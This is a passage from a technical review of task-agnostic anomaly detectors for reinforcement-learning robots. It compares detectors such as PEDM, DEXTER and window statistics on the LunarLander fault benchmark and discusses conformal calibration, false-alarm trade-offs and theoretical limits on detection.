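| Enlarged movements, Breakout | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Delayed readings, LunarLander | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Delayed readings, Breakout | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

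The averages support part of the inference, because a few simple statistics did almost as well over the four shared faults as DEXTER's hundreds of statistics and PEDM's neural networks. But the simple statistics were weak on Acrobot, which can't be seen from the average, and they failed on delayed readings. A delayed reading was normal a few steps earlier, so the delay hardly changes the average and spread of recent readings. On LunarLander, PEDM could partly detect the delay because the readings no longer matched the actions.

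The best detector for a given fault also depended on the task. When every movement became larger than normal, PEDM performed far better than simple statistics on Acrobot but far worse on Breakout, a video game that the detectors received as 128 numbers computed from recent frames. Those numbers may be harder for a dynamics model to predict than the angles and speeds of a pendulum. This reversal is a problem even for level 2, since refitting the same recipe to another task did not preserve its advantage.

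Statistics computed separately for each sensor also miss anomalies in how sensors relate to one another. A car's left and right wheel-speed sensors might each give ordinary readings while disagreeing with each other on a straight road. DEXTER and DEEDEE analyse each series on its own, so they cannot detect the mismatch. Nasvytis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test noise correlated between sensors.

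PEDM and DEXTER had similar AUROCs for the shared faults, but PEDM raised alarms after 12.5 steps on average and DEXTER after 46.4. Mittag and colleagues got better results with ACTI, which combines a one-step prediction with a window. ACTI uses one model to predict each transition forwards and another to predict it backwards. It measures how far the difference between the two likelihoods departs, in either direction, from its normal value at that step of the run, and averages the result over 20 steps. Its AUROC was 0.96, and it raised alarms after 11 steps on average. Without the backward model, it had a similar AUROC and raised alarms about two steps sooner.

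The forward version also responds to unusually small errors, so it might detect noise that makes readings too smooth, which a limit on large errors would miss. Mittag and colleagues did not test this. The method depends on knowing the normal value at each step, which they estimated from 20 fault-free runs for each policy. That works best when runs follow a similar course, as when an arm always starts from the same position. It would be less useful for a delivery robot that might be in a corridor at its hundredth step one day and in a lift the next.

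## Eight detectors and nine faults in one lunar-landing task

Mittag and colleagues could compare detectors on only four faults across their six tasks. OOD-RL-Bench, a benchmark that Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew had published in July 2026, uses a single task and varies the fault. It shows how much a detector's success depends on the fault when nothing else changes, but it cannot show whether a detector carries over to another task.

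In LunarLander, according to the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* documentation, a small spacecraft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and has to settle on a landing pad. At each step, the policy receives eight numbers: the craft's horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical speed, angle, rate of rotation, and whether each of its two legs touches the ground. It then fires the main engine, fires one of two side engines, or does nothing. A run that scores at least 200 points counts as a solution, and the single policy in the benchmark averaged about 230.

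### What each detector reads

Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to the same 30 normal runs of this policy. None of the detectors' scores depends on knowledge of landing, so all eight meet level 1.

| Detector | What it reads | When its score is high |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | current state | the state is far from the normal average, allowing for how readings vary together |
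| Density estimate | current state | few normal states lie nearby |
| Autoencoder | current state | the network rebuilds the state badly |
| CUSUM | states so far | small deviations have added up |
| Window statistics | recent states | averages, spreads or step-to-step changes are unusual |
| Lyapunov divergence | recent states | the trajectory quickly moves away from the most similar normal one |
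| Ensemble disagreement | state and action | several models predict different next states |
| PEDM | state, action and next state | no sampled prediction comes close to the real next state |

### Faults in a recording and faults in flight

Each fault begins at step 166 of a run of up to 500 steps and lasts to the end, which leaves at most 334 steps to detect it. Each fault has 20 runs.

| Fault | What changes | Where the experimenters add it |
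|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | all eight readings acquire random errors | recording |
| Dropout | readings drop to zero at random | recording |
| Correlation break | some readings swap values between time steps | recording |
| Regime switch | all readings shift and vary more | recording |
| Observation delay | readings arrive up to ten steps late | recording |
| Stuck actuator | the engines often repeat an old command | live flight |
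| Dynamics scaling | every movement becomes larger | live flight |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | movements become larger only when the main engine fires | live flight |
| Gradual drift | movements grow larger over 200 steps | live flight |

The experimenters can imitate a bad sensor by altering the numbers in a recording of a normal flight. But to imitate a bad engine, they had to fly the craft again with the fault switched on, because a stuck engine changes where the craft goes, which changes the next observation and the policy's next action. As they would with an ordinary log, the detectors in the stuck-actuator test received the policy's command rather than the one the engine carried out.

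The drawback of altering a recording is that the policy never reacts to the fault. Nasvytis and colleagues added their sensor noise during the run, so the policy did react to it. In OOD-RL-Bench, the policy always receives correct readings and only the detector receives the altered ones. This setup is realistic if the fault lies in the connection to a separate monitoring computer, but not if the sensor itself is broken. Five of the nine faults therefore could not have affected the landing, so detecting them is no evidence for assumption D, that a high score means the task is at risk.

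### Telling late from early

A lander falls, brakes, touches down and comes to rest, so late steps differ from early ones even in a perfect flight. The usual AUROC compares the steps before and after the fault's onset in the same run, so any upward drift in a detector's score raises its AUROC. A detector that ignored the sensors and used the step number as its score would have an AUROC of 1 on all nine faults.

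Mittag and colleagues measured this effect with a null baseline, the AUROC on fault-free runs whose later part is labelled as anomalous. Without drift, this AUROC should be about 0.5. It was 0.812 for Lyapunov divergence and between 0.64 and 0.68 for five other detectors, including PEDM and window statistics. It was 0.376 for the density estimate, whose scores tended to fall during a run, so the usual comparison understates its performance.

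The main results therefore use matched-time AUROC, which compares a faulty run with a clean run at the same time steps. The clock would score exactly 0.5 on this measure because both runs contain the same step numbers. Averaged over the nine faults, Lyapunov divergence and PEDM scored almost equally well under the usual comparison, at 0.901 and 0.935. With matched-time AUROC, Lyapunov divergence fell to 0.539, barely above chance, while PEDM fell to 0.874.

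The benchmark also includes a simpler correction, which subtracts the null AUROC from the usual one and adds 0.5. Applied to the averages, it gives 0.589 for Lyapunov divergence (0.901 − 0.812 + 0.5), fairly close to the same-time figure, but less than 0.80 for PEDM, well below 0.874. Subtraction can remove too much because an AUROC cannot exceed 1, so drift and a real fault cannot both add their full effect to it.

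Even when the two flights are compared at the same time step, they can differ in more than the fault itself. After an engine fault, a craft might still be hovering at step 400 when its clean counterpart is already on the ground. Mittag and colleagues allow detectors to use such consequences of a fault.

A deployed agent has no matching fault-free run to compare with, but engineers can learn what score is normal at each step. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, found that their scores varied considerably within each run, often starting at their lowest, and used thresholds that change over time. In the six-task comparison, Mittag and colleagues tested the same idea on ACTI at the middle fault severity. Using a separate normal value for each step, instead of one for the whole run, raised the AUROC by only 0.009 but triggered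 the alarm about 16 steps earlier.

*Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) describes the same problem outside reinforcement learning and calls it run-to-failure bias. Many recordings stop when the machine breaks, so labelling the last point as anomalous has an excellent chance of being right. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, found a related problem in monitors that predict whether a robot will fail. Successful runs stop at success, while failed runs continue to the time limit, so a clock that raises an alarm late enough flags mostly failures. On a pushing task, such a clock reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left alone) of 0.971, compared with 0.712 for Römer and colleagues' monitor. In a controlled test on 816 new episodes, changing only the rule for when runs stop raised the clock's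 balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965. On a measure that rewards early alarms, though, the clock never did significantly better than Römer and colleagues' monitor.

### Which detector suits which fault

The next table lists the detector with the highest same-time AUROC for each fault and the one with the shortest average delay. If a detector never raises an alarm, its delay counts as 334 steps.

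| Fault | Highest AUROC | AUROC | Delay | Fastest alarm | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Dropout | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Correlation break | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.0 | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Regime switch | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.0 | Mahalanobis | 0.981 | 0.0 |
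| Stuck actuator | Density estimate | 0.919 | 45.3 | Mahalanobis | 0.889 | 32.1 |
| Dynamics scaling | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 | Window statistics | 0.899 | 26.9 |
| Gradual drift | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 | Window statistics | 0.799 | 81.3 |
| Observation delay | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 | Window statistics | 0.533 | 72.6 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 | CUSUM | 0.470 | 145.9 |

Most of this follows from what each detector takes as input. Noise, dropout and swapped values all make the readings jump between steps, whereas a falling spacecraft's readings normally change smoothly, so window statistics detect these faults almost perfectly. A regime switch moves the readings outside their normal range, which the density estimate can detect from a single state. The density estimate also did best on the stuck actuator. It has no information about the engines, but the craft soon drifts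 into positions and angles that are rare in normal flights, and it detects those. PEDM did best on delayed readings and on the three faults that change how the craft responds to its engines or to gravity.

Mittag and colleagues expected CUSUM to do best on lasting shifts, but it was not the best detector even for gradual drift, and it averaged 0.495 over the nine faults. The autoencoder was not the best detector for any fault.

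PEDM had the highest average AUROC (0.874), followed by window statistics (0.839) and the density estimate (0.730). That order depends on the mix of faults. On the four faults where PEDM led, it averaged 0.78 and window statistics averaged 0.68. On the other five, PEDM averaged 0.95 and window statistics 0.97, so window statistics would have ranked first if the benchmark had included only those five. The four shared faults in the six-task comparison are all among those five, and window statistics scored higher than PEDM on LunarLander in that comparison, with an AUROC of 0.913 against 0.885.

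Detection also depends on the size of the fault. PEDM's AUROC of 0.927 for dynamics scaling was for a drastic fault that made every movement 2.2 times its normal size. Its AUROC fell to 0.826 when movements were 1.6 times normal, and to 0.608 when they were 1.15 times normal.

### Why two faults stayed hard

A delay gives detectors that read only states almost nothing to detect, because the recording jumps back once, at the onset, and then continues as in the normal flight. PEDM has a little more to detect, because the movement it observes belongs to an earlier command. If the readings lag by five steps and the policy has just fired the main engine, PEDM predicts that the craft will start to slow down, but the readings still show it falling freely. If the policy has instead given the same command for the past five steps, the old movement also fits the current command, and there is no mismatch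 to detect. That probably explains much of why PEDM's AUROC was only 0.697.

PEDM also lacks some of the information it would need to detect a delay. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) says that an agent whose observations arrive a fixed number of steps late needs the last observation it received and all its actions since then to act well. PEDM uses one action at a time. A detector that stored the last ten actions could check whether the readings fit an older command better than the current one, but OOD-RL-Bench includes no such detector.

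Action-conditioned dynamics should suit PEDM, since it knows when the main engine fires and can learn what normally happens next. Its low AUROC may come partly from the labels. The benchmark counts every step after the onset as anomalous, including steps when the main engine is off and the craft moves normally. Suppose the engine fires on a share f of the steps, and a detector separates those steps perfectly from normal ones but gives ordinary scores on the rest. Its AUROC is then

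f × 1 + (1 − f) × 0.5 = 0.5 + f/2.

If the engine fired on 27 per cent of steps, even this detector would get only about 0.636, the same as PEDM. Mittag and colleagues do not report how often this policy fired the engine. In the six-task comparison, however, they excluded this fault from LunarLander because at least one policy took the chosen action on fewer than 20 or more than 80 per cent of normal steps.

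The labels do not explain why PEDM failed to raise an alarm. It needed only one successful detection per run, yet its average delay on this fault was the full 334 steps.

### A good ranking with a late alarm

PEDM had the best average AUROC but also the longest average delay, 271.9 of 334 possible steps. A detector can have both because AUROC depends only on how the steps rank, while an alarm requires a score above a threshold. For PEDM, Mittag and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score in held-out normal runs, as Haider and colleagues had done. For most of the other detectors, they used a high percentile of the normal scores so that a few extreme steps would not determine the threshold.

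A detector can score faulty steps above almost all normal ones and still never raise an alarm. Suppose it gives 99 of every 100 normal steps a score of 1 and the other a score of 10, and gives every step after a fault a score of 2. The faulty step scores higher in 99 per cent of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.99. If the threshold is the highest normal score, the detector never raises an alarm. If the threshold is the 95th percentile of normal scores, it raises one immediately after the fault, but it also raises a false alarm on one normal step in every hundred. PEDM's errors on normal steps may have a similar pattern, since touching the ground changes a lander's speed abruptly and could be hard to predict.

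The averages over all nine faults show little relation between AUROC and delay. The last column gives the share of normal steps that would raise an alarm if the threshold were low enough to flag 95 per cent of faulty steps.

| Detector | AUROC | Delay, steps | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 271.9 | 38% |
| Window statistics | 0.839 | 49.2 | 38% |
| Density estimate | 0.730 | 163.1 | 61% |
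| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 131.6 | 64% |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130.3 | 67% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 108.9 | 74% |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 261.6 | 74% |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 145.5 | 81% |

The false-alarm figures are very poor when a detector must flag 95 per cent of faulty steps, but an operator doesn't need that many flagged, since a single early alarm can be enough to stop the robot.

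Delays are only comparable between detectors that raise false alarms equally often. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate the trade-off with a signal whose average rises at step 500 by a tenth of its standard deviation. A CUSUM rule with a limit of 2 detects the change 60 steps later. A limit of 1 would detect it much sooner, but it also raises a false alarm at step 112. For independent observations, they give the shortest average delay that any rule can achieve when false alarms are rare:

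delay ≈ |ln α| / D

Here α is the false-alarm rate per step, and D is the KL divergence of the signal's distribution after the change from its distribution before it. Going from one false alarm every 20 steps to one every 500 raises |ln α| from 3.0 to 6.2, which roughly doubles the shortest possible detection delay. With a plain threshold on single scores, the delay can grow far more, because the threshold ignores evidence from earlier steps.

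In their later six-task comparison, Mittag and colleagues removed the difference between thresholds by setting almost all of them at the 95th percentile of normal scores. Nearly all the detectors then raised alarms on about 5 per cent of new normal steps. This time PEDM was faster than window statistics, with an average delay of 12.5 steps against 38.9, although the tasks and faults were also different. The rule kept the false-alarm rate close to its target for very different scores, which supports the part of assumption E that concerns normal data. But 5 per cent is a high false-alarm rate. It means about 25 alarms in a normal run of 500 steps, and a detector that raised alarms at random at that rate would have an average delay of only 19 steps. PEDM's short delay must therefore be partly due to alarms that would have occurred without a fault.

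Smoothing involves a similar trade-off. At the middle severity, averaging ACTI's score over 20 steps instead of using single steps raised its AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened its delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. An engineer whose robot can fall over within five steps may prefer the single-step score despite its lower AUROC.

### Choosing a detector means guessing the fault

Mittag and colleagues conclude from OOD-RL-Bench that any single detector will detect some kinds of fault poorly, but the average loss in AUROC is smaller than this suggests. An engineer who knew each fault in advance and always used the best of the eight detectors would get an average AUROC of 0.893, only about 0.02 more than with PEDM alone. PEDM is thus a reasonable default for an engineer who doesn't know which fault will occur and considers all nine equally likely.

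But that expectation is itself a guess about the fault. If broken sensors are the main worry, window statistics rank the steps better than PEDM. With the July thresholds, they also raise an alarm within one step of noise or dropout, while PEDM takes at least 115 steps on every fault. If the readings may arrive late, window statistics are almost useless. Running all eight detectors at once would avoid the choice but produce more false alarms. If each raised an alarm on 1 per cent of normal steps, independently of the others, nearly 8 per cent of normal steps would have at least one alarm.

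Results on tabular data are similar. *ADBench* (2022) tested 30 algorithms on 57 datasets and found no unsupervised algorithm that was statistically better than the rest. Each did well when its assumptions matched the type of anomaly. One algorithm was best at finding points that are unusual only compared with their neighbours, and another was best at finding points far from all normal data. Knowing the type of anomaly could even help more than having labelled examples of it. Röchner (2025), in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, argues that general rankings give engineers little help, and that researchers should compare detectors within groups of similar applications. One group might be robots with the same kinds of sensor and the same likely faults. Such comparisons would give an engineer better advice, but the engineer would first have to describe the robot and what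 might go wrong with it.

None of the eight scores uses task knowledge, and the policy and the task stayed the same throughout, yet the best detector still depended on the fault. An engineer choosing among level 1 scores therefore needs knowledge that the scores don't provide.

### What more tasks would have to add

OOD-RL-Bench has one task, one policy and eight sensor readings, and each of these could affect its rankings. The density estimate did better than Mahalanobis distance in July and again on LunarLander in the six-task comparison, with an AUROC of 0.816 against 0.753. The ranking reversed on a simulated humanoid with 45 readings, where the density estimate scored 0.666 and Mahalanobis distance 0.959. The density of normal states is generally harder to estimate when there are more readings, so a result from eight readings may not hold for a more complex robot.

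Results from a single policy can also mislead. In a pilot with one policy and the usual AUROC, giving ACTI the agent's actions seemed to raise its AUROC by 0.09, but the gain was 0.010 with ten policies per task and the same-time comparison.

The same fault setting can be trivial for one robot and disastrous for another, so researchers also need a way to make a fault comparably severe on different tasks. Before testing any detector, Mittag and colleagues measured how much each fault altered the recorded data or the executed actions, and chose five levels of effect for each combination of task and fault. Only 39 of the 54 combinations passed their checks. Observation delay failed on four of the six tasks because a longer delay sometimes altered the readings less. This may happen when a robot runs, because its legs are back in nearly the same position after a delay of one full stride. Action-conditioned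 dynamics also failed on four tasks, so the two hardest faults in July remain largely untested elsewhere.

Both studies add one fault at a time, though a real robot might have a noisy sensor and a weak motor at once. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026) also finds this one-at-a-time approach in the type-by-type experiments of general anomaly benchmarks. Neither study relates the anomaly scores to the reward that the policy lost, which a test of assumption D would require. Both also fit every detector to normal runs of the same policy that it would later monitor. The six-task comparison can therefore provide evidence for levels 2 and 3, but a test of level 4 would have to use a detector fitted to the lander, unchanged, on another machine.

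## What can be guaranteed without examples of anomalies

A missed fault can let a dangerous run continue, and frequent false alarms teach operators to ignore the detector, as Mittag and colleagues point out. False alarms occur during normal behaviour, which engineers can record before the robot goes into service, so statistical theory can limit them under fairly mild conditions. How often the detector misses faults depends on how the robot behaves after a fault. A task-agnostic detector has no examples of that behaviour, so any useful limit on misses needs an assumption about the faults.

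### Setting the threshold by rank

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn any score into a decision with a known error rate. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a simple version called split conformal prediction. For an anomaly detector, it works as follows:

1. Fit the detector to one set of normal data.
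2. Compute its score on n further normal examples that played no part in the fitting.
3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and set the threshold at the one ranked ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Raise an alarm whenever a new score exceeds the threshold.

With 99 normal scores and α = 5 per cent, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If nothing distinguishes a new normal score from these 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined sorted list. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5 per cent. Ties can only lower this probability.

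The argument does not depend on the quality of the score. A poor world model makes large errors on normal data, but these errors also raise the threshold, so the false-alarm rate stays at 5 per cent. However, the detector misses more faults.

The "+ 1" matters when normal data are scarce. With 20 scores and a limit of 5 per cent, the threshold should be the 20th smallest score. Without the "+ 1", it would be the 19th smallest, and a new normal score would exceed it 9.5 per cent of the time, by taking either of the top two places out of 21. With fewer than 19 scores, the formula gives a rank higher than n, so no score in the list is high enough. A limit of 1 per cent needs at least 99 scores. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, omits the correction, so its error level is only approximate.

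Even with the right rank, the 5 per cent false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. With 99 independent scores, about one set in 20 gives a threshold whose actual false-alarm rate is above 9 per cent.

### Why single steps are the wrong unit

The proof requires the old and new scores to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though each card changes the odds for the next.

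The steps of a trajectory are not exchangeable, because nearby steps are more alike than distant ones. Suppose a robot's prediction error rises with its load, which varies between runs but not within a run. An engineer who calibrates on 99 steps from a single run gets 99 almost identical scores. If the next run has a heavier load, every step raises an alarm. With randomly chosen loads, this happens half the time, so the average false-alarm rate is about 50 per cent instead of 5.

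Data from another task cause a similar problem, because the normal size of the errors differs between tasks. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that one can correct such a shift by weighting each calibration score in proportion to how much more likely its data are under the new conditions than under the old ones.

If a drone carries a parcel on 10 per cent of its calibration flights, and flights with a parcel always have higher scores, a 5 per cent threshold flags half of the parcel flights. If the drone moves to a route where half of its flights carry parcels, the false-alarm rate rises to 25 per cent. Weighting raises the threshold until it flags only a tenth of parcel flights, which restores the overall rate to 5 per cent. This works only if the new share of parcel flights is known and every situation on the new route was possible on the old one. A robot with different joints satisfies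 neither condition. An engineer with enough data from that robot to estimate the weights could calibrate on those data instead. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies thresholds from known tasks to new ones on the assumption that exchangeability holds approximately, which does not give a strict limit on the false-alarm rate.

### From one step to a whole run

Even a detector that correctly limits false alarms to 1 per cent per step has a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of raising at least one in a run of 500 independent steps. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the engineer would need a limit of about 0.01 per cent per step, and at least 9,700 independent calibration scores to set it.

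Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the probability of m independent new scores all staying below the threshold is at least (1 − α)ᵐ and approaches this value as the calibration set grows. With little calibration data, it can be noticeably higher. If the threshold is the largest of 99 calibration scores, 500 new scores all stay below it only when the largest of all 599 is among the original 99, which has a probability of 99/599, or 17 per cent. The other 83 per cent of runs contain at least one false alarm. Correlated steps tend to produce false alarms in clusters, so fewer runs contain one, but calculating how many fewer requires knowing the correlations.

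Calibrating on whole normal runs limits the probability of a false alarm during a new run. For example, an engineer can record the highest score in each of 99 normal runs and set the threshold at the 95th smallest of these maxima. A new normal run then has at most a 5 per cent probability of raising an alarm at any point. Steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, because only the runs have to be exchangeable. This assumption is reasonable if the policy stays the same and each run starts under the same range of conditions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates on successful runs and gives a guarantee of this kind for new successful runs that are no longer than the calibration runs.

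The same reasoning applies to Haider and colleagues' threshold for PEDM, which is the largest error in five held-out runs. A new normal run exceeds it only if that run has the largest error of all six, so the probability of a false alarm during the run is at most one in six, or 17 per cent. This limit is the same for HalfCheetah's 1,000-step runs and Cartpole's much shorter ones, so it permits far fewer false alarms per step on HalfCheetah.

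Römer and colleagues call the maximum over a run simple but conservative. A single threshold has to be high enough for the noisiest part of the run, so it would miss the elbow fault in Domberg and Schildbach's arm, because that fault caused smaller errors than picking up the ball. *Robot-WATCHDOG* instead compares each score with the average normal score at that step, and bases the threshold on the largest deviation in each run. The elbow fault would then stand out from the low errors that are normal once the ball is in place, if the arm always picks up the ball at about the same time.

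The guarantee also no longer holds when normal behaviour changes. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which calibrates on the maximum of a smoothed score, lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in the operator's behaviour among the causes. Conformal calibration therefore satisfies the false-alarm part of assumption E only while conditions stay the same, and it needs fresh normal runs on each task. Like rescaling the error, it can support level 3 but not level 4.

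### A limit on what any detector can detect

Let P be the distribution of the data that a detector reads in normal operation, and Q their distribution after some change. The data can be single readings, transitions or recordings of whole runs. Let R be the set of data that raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate is then P(R) and the detection rate is Q(R), and their difference is

Q(R) − P(R) = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)], summed over all x in R.

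This sum is largest when R contains exactly the data that the change makes more likely. It then equals the total variation distance between P and Q,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|, summed over all x.

The factor of ½ appears because both distributions add up to 1, so the probability that some data gain is the probability that others lose. For every detector, therefore,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q).

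Suppose that a sensor on a robot can report three conditions:

| Reading | Normal | After the fault | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Wobble | 0.08 | 0.20 | +0.12 |
| Jolt | 0.02 | 0.10 | +0.08 |

The distance between the distributions of normal and faulty readings is 0.20, so no rule for single readings can have a detection rate more than 20 percentage points above its false alarm rate. An alarm for every wobble or jolt reaches this limit, detecting 30 per cent of faulty readings with a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. An alarm for jolts alone detects 10 per cent, with a false alarm rate of 2 per cent.

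The bound also limits the AUROC, which is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. If the distance is V, the detection rate cannot exceed the false-alarm rate plus V, or exceed 1, so the area is at most ½ + V − V²/2. For the sensor, this limit is 0.68.

Using more data can raise the limit. Suppose a fault shifts a reading by 0.4 and normal readings have a standard deviation of 0.3. The distance between the normal and faulty distributions is then about 0.50 for one reading and 0.96 for the average of ten independent readings. A larger network or a more complicated score cannot raise the limit using the same data.

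If a change does not alter the distribution of the data a detector uses, the distance is zero, and the detector flags the change exactly as often as it raises false alarms. For example, Nasvytis and colleagues' noise is correlated with its value two steps earlier, so a detector that uses only two consecutive readings cannot distinguish it in this way, but one that uses ten can. Whether the change shows in the data (Assumption A) therefore depends on how much of the trajectory the detector uses at once.

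A large distance does not guarantee that a particular detector will succeed. Suppose a model's prediction error is normally +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a fault makes it always +1. The distance between the two distributions is 0.5 for a single step and 0.999 for ten steps, since ten positive errors in a row would normally occur once in 1,024 times. But a score based on the absolute error, like Domberg and Schildbach's, is 1 both before and after the fault.

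Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that any detector that can give different inputs the same score does no better than random guessing on some changed distribution. The proof moves probability between inputs with the same score, which changes the data but not the distribution of scores. They also prove that no method can be perfect when normal and changed data overlap. In such cases, they show, a wrong model of the normal data can detect a change better than a perfect one, so a more accurate world model is not necessarily a better detector.

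Labelled examples of anomalies make it possible to limit how often a detector misses them. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies conformal calibration to a robot that handles a bottle, and limits the probability of accepting an action that would spill the bottle's contents. But this requires data showing which actions cause spills, and the limit covers only spills like those in the data.

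### A detector with a claimed detection rate

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, claim to guarantee a detection rate without examples of anomalies. They call a transition out of distribution if its probability in use differs from its probability in training. They intend this definition to cover both states that the agent rarely visited in training and environments whose dynamics have changed.

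Their formal condition compares the next state with the average next state in the training data. They chose it so that very random transitions would also count as out of distribution, even if the agent has encountered them often. An alarm under this definition therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anything has changed. For example, a drone in a gusty doorway could meet the condition on every flight, because its next position is unpredictable whatever it does.

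The detector uses five conditional variational autoencoders, which Prashant and colleagues train from different random starting weights. Each one receives the current state as a label, compresses the next state into a Gaussian code and rebuilds it from the code and the label. It should rebuild the next state accurately for common transitions and badly for rare ones. The detector does not receive the action, but the current state determines the intended action because the policy is fixed.

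To calibrate the detector, Prashant and colleagues run the agent for M further steps in the training environment and sort the 5M reconstruction errors, five per transition, from smallest to largest. The threshold is the error ranked δ × 5M. A transition raises an alarm when all five of its errors are at or above the threshold, and they state that this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ.

With M = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 250th smallest of 5,000 errors. About 95 per cent of normal errors are at least that large, so a single autoencoder would raise an alarm on about 95 per cent of normal transitions. If anomalous errors tend to be at least as large as normal ones, it would also detect at least 95 per cent of anomalous transitions. But a detector that raised alarms at random on 95 per cent of steps would have the same detection rate. The calibration data contain no information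 about anomalies, and nothing in the method ensures that anomalous errors are larger. In Wen and colleagues' newly opened maze room, for example, prediction errors were mostly smaller than in familiar places.

Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate comes with a high false-positive rate. To reduce false positives, they use five autoencoders and require all five errors to exceed the threshold. If the errors were independent, this would lower the false-positive rate from 95 to 77 per cent. However, the requirement also makes detection harder. Even if each error exceeds the threshold at least 95 per cent of the time, all five may do so together only 75 per cent of the time, so the claimed rate of 1 − δ does not follow for the ensemble.

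Choosing δ = 0.95 instead would put the threshold near the top of the normal errors and give a single autoencoder a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent per step. This is essentially conformal calibration, which bounds the rate of false alarms but not of misses. The bound would not be strict here, because the calibration errors come from consecutive steps.

The experiments cover four simulated tasks, with 2,000 episodes for each. In 1,000 of them nothing changed, in 500 the agent's actions were randomly disturbed, and in 500 the physics had randomly chosen settings, such as a pendulum with between a tenth and ten times its usual mass. The table gives the AUROC:

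| Task and change | Autoencoders | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, physics | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| LunarLander, actions | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Ant, physics | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Ant, actions | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Pendulum, physics | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Pendulum, actions | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Cartpole, physics | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Cartpole, actions | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

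Averaged over both kinds of change, the autoencoders did best of the three on every task, though DEXTER detected disturbed actions better on three of the four. In the unchanged environments, the autoencoders distinguished rarely visited, unpredictable states from familiar ones with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.94. Random settings can fall close to the original ones, in which case the total variation bound limits how well any detector could do. The results are useful for a level 2 method because the same procedure worked fairly well on four tasks after refitting. They do not test the guarantee, because the AUROC does not depend on the choice of δ.

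### When normal data are enough to learn from

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies whether any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar data from independent normal examples alone. The test data mix normal and anomalous examples in an unknown proportion. Detection counts as learnable if the algorithm's error approaches that of the best available detector as the training data grow. A single bound on how slowly the error approaches that level must hold for every pair of normal and anomalous distributions under consideration.

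If every pair is possible, detection is not learnable with any non-trivial class of detectors. The main obstacle is that normal and anomalous readings can overlap. In the sensor example above, a wobble can occur with or without the fault. If 1 per cent of the test readings are faulty, most wobbles are normal and the detector should ignore them. If half are faulty, most wobbles come from the fault and the detector should raise an alarm. The detector cannot learn which case applies from normal training data.

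In ordinary classification, a class of rules is learnable if its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way, is finite. Fang and colleagues prove that a finite VC dimension does not guarantee learnability in anomaly detection, even when normal and anomalous data never overlap. They obtain similar impossibility results when they measure success by the AUROC.

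They also show that a sufficiently large neural network can learn to separate normal from anomalous data if the two do not overlap and only finitely many inputs are possible. A small grid world has finitely many possible inputs. So does a digital camera, but there are 256¹²²⁸⁸ possible 64 × 64 colour images with 256 levels per colour, far too many for training data to cover.

Another condition allows only finitely many normal distributions. It also requires that, for each one, a single detector be close to the best possible both on normal data and on every kind of anomaly that might accompany it. An engineer with one robot and one task has only one normal distribution, but cannot tell from its data whether the second requirement holds.

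Detection can also be learnable when the data are not too concentrated in small regions and a perfect detector exists within a suitably limited class. These conditions exclude faults such as a temperature sensor that freezes at exactly 20 degrees, an ordinary value. Finally, if every anomaly is more than a distance τ from all normal data and the space of possible data is bounded, a nearest-neighbour detector can learn to find the anomalies. Each of these conditions restricts the anomalies, the possible data or both, and Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

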